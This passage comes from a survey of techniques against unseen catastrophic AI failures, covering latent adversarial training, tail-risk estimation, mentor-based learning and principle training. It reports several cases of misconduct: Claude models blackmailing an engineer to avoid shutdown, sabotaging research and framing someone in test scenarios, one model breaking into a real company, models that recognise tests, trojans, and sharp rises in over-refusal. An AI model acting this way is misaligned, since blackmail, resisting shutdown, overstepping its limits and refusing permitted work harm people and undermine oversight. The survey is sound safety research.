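For each example, the inner step looks for the change $\delta_i$, kept small by the limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $L$ on the right output $y_i$. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives the right output despite the change. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change to the input instead.

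The search for $\delta_i$ can follow a gradient because internal activations vary smoothly, while text changes one token at a time. It may therefore find failures with triggers nobody could guess, such as the cryptographic hash in Filan's example. The method assumes that a small perturbation can produce the internal activations behind an unseen failure. It also trains the model on many activations that no real input could produce.

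Casper and colleagues tested this by planting *trojans* in models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data without the triggers and checked whether the trojans had weakened. They also tried kinds of attack that the training had not included.

On an image classifier, latent training gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, as measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The gain in this area was 68% larger than with ordinary adversarial training for both new attacks and trojans triggered by a small image patch, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by a natural feature.

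The advantage was much smaller for text. On the injury data from Redwood Research's project, the gain was 1.1% larger for attacks written by people and 1.0% larger for trojans. The third test used Llama-2-7B-chat and two data sets with the same eight trojans. Latent training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one data set but worse with the other. Under some settings, both methods and random disturbances made the trojans more entrenched.

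Casper and colleagues warn that the results depend on which layer the training disturbs, and that no principled way exists to choose the size of the disturbance. They chose layers by comparing performance on clean data and under attack. A developer with no known failures could plant trojans and make the same comparison, but settings that remove planted trojans may not work on the real failure.

### Aim the disturbance at a known kind of harm

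A developer who can describe the harm but can't get the model to cause it can choose a disturbance to the model's internal activity that pushes it toward that harm. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmful reply and looks for the change in activity that makes that reply most likely. Another model can write the harmful replies, so the model in training never has to fail on its own.

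Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with refusal training and a similar disturbance to the model's representation of the input words. An attack that starts the model's reply with a few compliant words worked 49% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B, 14% after refusal training alone and 7% after the combined method. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They also report better removal of trojans with unknown triggers, provided they had a rough description of the unwanted response. The untargeted version, which needs no harmful replies, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

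A single harmful reply per prompt shows the model only a narrow range of failures. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead learned 512 disturbances at an early layer. They chose these to cause large changes at a later layer, in directions as different from each other as possible. Some made the model comply directly, while others made it role-play, write code or switch language. The researchers then trained the model to refuse under all of them.

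The table compares this with the targeted method on an attack that hides harmful requests in code. The attack score runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Model | Attack score: original | Targeted | Many disturbances | Over-refusal: original | Targeted | Many disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
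| Mistral 7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The targeted method barely helped against this attack, although it worked well against most of the others. The variety of disturbances seems to matter more than their number, because training on the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as training on all 512. Over-refusal still rose to between two and four times its original level. Some of the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the over-refusal test, so over-refusal could be worse on other prompts.

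Chen and colleagues' method doesn't require harmful replies, but it still starts from 1,000 harmful prompts. Such prompts are easy to get for a topic like nerve gas, but they would have been hard to get for Claude's break-ins.

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, also train without harmful prompts. They train a model to agree with 45 statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with 21 that express traits such as malice, while disturbances push it towards the opposite answers. On Llama 3, this training cut the success rate of one automated attack from 27% to zero and another from 26% to 6%. When they trained it to give the opposite answers, the second attack's success rate rose to 38%, so the content of the statements matters.

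On Llama 2, the success rates of the same attacks fell only from 40% to 34% and from 21% to 20%. Standard latent training stopped nearly all attacks on that model but cut the model's score on harmless requests from 78% to 13%. On a hard test of over-refusal, the model trained on personality statements refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts, and the one with standard latent training refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues show that training without any harmful examples can improve safety, but a developer would have to fix the over-refusal before using the method.

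### Estimate the risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, even when nobody can find an input that makes it do so. Training could then try to lower the estimate. The Center, a research non-profit, illustrates the idea with an AI engineering assistant $M$ that reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. The assistant must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A *catastrophe detector* $C$ judges each action, and the goal is to estimate

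$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big),$$

where $D$ is a distribution of project descriptions. The detector is too expensive to run on every suggestion after training.

Suppose the detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is active in one case in 100 and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. No amount of sampling could measure that directly, but a few thousand ordinary cases are enough to estimate how often each feature is active. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, because if one cause activates all 20 features together, the true probability could be one in 100.

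A more general method treats the assistant and the detector as one large network:

1. Describe the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian, which has a mean for each quantity and a covariance for each pair.
2. Work out the mean and covariance of the activity at the next layer, and approximate that layer with a new Gaussian.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Read off the probability that the detector's final output is "catastrophe".

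To reduce the risk, training would involve searching for the Gaussian distribution of inputs with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then adjusting the model to lower that probability. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search is for a distribution and doesn't require finding an input that causes a failure.

The method could help most with a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, perhaps too rarely for any search to find. But it would still cause catastrophes far more often than a model with no harmful intent, because harmful plans are too complex to produce by accident. A rough estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe is therefore enough to distinguish the two.

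The Alignment Research Center describes two serious flaws in working layer by layer. The first is that each approximation discards information about how the network calculated something. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

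The other flaw concerns combinations of activity that no real input could produce. If the approximation allows them, the estimate may include failures that can't happen. If it rules them out, the estimate is exact for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if that distribution includes a failing input. The method was meant to avoid having to find such an input.

The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and a useful model must be able to avoid triggering it almost entirely. A detector that catches a given catastrophe only occasionally could still reveal a dangerous model, but one that never catches it would make the model look safe. Nobody at the Center knew how to build a detector that meets both conditions. Their default plan was to use a weaker, trusted AI system, give it more time and permission to question the stronger model,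 and instruct it to flag anything it doesn't understand.

When the Center published the proposal, its estimates had not beaten importance sampling. The later tests by Wu and Hilton, who both contributed to the proposal, and by Parulekar and Liu involved only the probability of a single token, which is much simpler than a detector's verdict on an engineering plan. The estimate also applies only to the distribution $D$. If deployment includes a situation that $D$ leaves out, a low estimate gives little information about the risk there.

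### Let the model ask for help

A model that can ask somebody what to do may avoid a catastrophe without ever having seen one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces one situation per round. It can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

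$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

Even a tiny risk per round adds up, and most theories of learning set a target far too weak to prevent this. They require only that the average *regret* per round approach zero, where regret is the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy. Like Christiano's target for low-stakes situations, this allows an occasional fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the reference and require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

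There is a proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. Intuitively, a mentor's policy can be so complicated that past answers don't determine what the mentor would do in the next case.

It becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. Even simple rules can fail this condition. Suppose a doctor approves any dose below some cut-off. An adversary can keep presenting doses ever closer to the cut-off, and the learner may keep guessing wrong. If the doses are spread out at random, few fall close to the cut-off and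 the learner soon does well. The theorem also covers many classes that fail the condition, provided the inputs are not too concentrated.

The result also depends on *local generalisation*:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $L$ is a constant. If two situations are close together, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds little risk. The agent relies on this assumption instead of a known failure because it never observes how risky its own actions were.

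*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption that similar cases carry similar risks would fail for a description that recorded only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

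Their algorithm works as follows in each round:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.

The agent also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. Each time the agent goes ahead with a wrong action, it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, for example, 50 wrong actions would add at most five percentage points.

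A smaller $\varepsilon$ is safer but requires more questions, because fewer situations count as familiar. The number of questions can grow like $1/\varepsilon^n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. For the researchers' choice of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table illustrates this bound with every constant set to one.

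| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee has no practical value for them as it stands. Real situations may vary in far fewer ways than the bound allows. If so, the algorithm could do much better. Even then, a chatbot with ChatGPT's volume that asked about one message in 10,000 would need people to answer 250,000 questions a day.

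The 2025 paper also extends the theory to agents whose actions change their future permanently. The researchers give the example of two unlabelled actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Without help, an agent can only learn which is which by trying one and risking permanently low reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an early disaster counts against the agent in every later round. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often, even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start again.

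The agent is still only about as safe as its mentor, and it has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Claude's break-ins show how it could fail to do so. The exercises probably looked much like others the models had done, apart from the open internet connection. Unless the measure of distance weighted that difference heavily, an agent following this algorithm might not have asked its mentor.

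### Make the mistakes in a safe training phase

An earlier forum post, *Online Learning 2*, describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor that needs no mentor after training. It treats the problem as a *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and learns their payoffs by trying them. Here, each arm is a complete policy. Catastrophes do no harm during an exploration phase, because they are simulated or because people assess the proposed action without carrying it out. The learner must then commit to one arm for deployment.

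The payoff of an arm is its reward minus a penalty, which is its risk of catastrophe divided by $\tau$, the tiny level of risk considered acceptable. If $\tau$ is one in a billion, an arm that is certain to cause a catastrophe has its payoff reduced by a billion times the largest reward. Sampling ordinary cases would then take an enormous number of trials, for the same reason that a huge penalty makes gradients noisy.

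The learner instead samples from a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each arm. The guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning it gives every dangerous input at least $1/a$ of the probability it has among that arm's actual catastrophes, for some known number $a$. The learner also caps the penalty for risky arms. The number of trials then depends on $a$ rather than $1/\tau$, so a guess that is off by a factor of 100 could still save a huge number of trials.

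The guess works like a proposal distribution, and it fails in the same way if it leaves out a failure mode. *Online Learning 2* says that finding a good enough guess for every arm and input may be very hard. The method also requires knowing the distribution of inputs in deployment and having at least one arm with no risk.

The exploration phase must also be safe. Claude's security exercises turned out not to be, and the post warns that an AI system might escape its simulation. Asking a mentor removes the need for both a safe exploration phase and a guess about the danger, but someone has to be available to answer during deployment.

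### Teach principles that might cover the failure

A developer who can't identify the failure can still teach the model why certain kinds of action are wrong. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

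The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on replies in which the model did nothing wrong, but this helped surprisingly little. The replies worked much better when the researchers instructed the model writing them to think about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. Training on a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the best results for the amount of data.

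| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this final rewrite, the rate was 19%.

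Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test scenarios but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The advice data gave the best overall result in those audits. Training on the test cases may therefore be worse than useless for a developer worried about unseen failures, because it removes a warning sign and leaves the underlying problem in place.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

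They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. A large set of such documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that documents can change how a model generalises. Two models trained on different documents and then given identical alignment fine-tuning ended up with different values.

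This approach assumes that the unseen failure would violate a principle the model has learned, and that the model will apply that principle in the new situation. The experiments only partly test this assumption. The researchers already knew about the blackmail and tried many data sets, choosing among them partly by their results on the test scenarios. The audits are better evidence, but they too cover a limited set of failures. A rate of 1% is also far too high for a catastrophe, and although Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero, that result applies only to the scenarios tested.

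Claude's break-ins were a harder test of these techniques. Anthropic had used them on every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company. The training may have prevented other failures, but a principle against harming real people doesn't help much if the model thinks its target is fictional.

A fairer test would hold back a known failure mode from training, as is done when choosing a data mixture, and also hide it from the people who design the training until they have chosen a final model. If the training doesn't prevent that failure, there is little reason to expect it to prevent one that nobody has seen.
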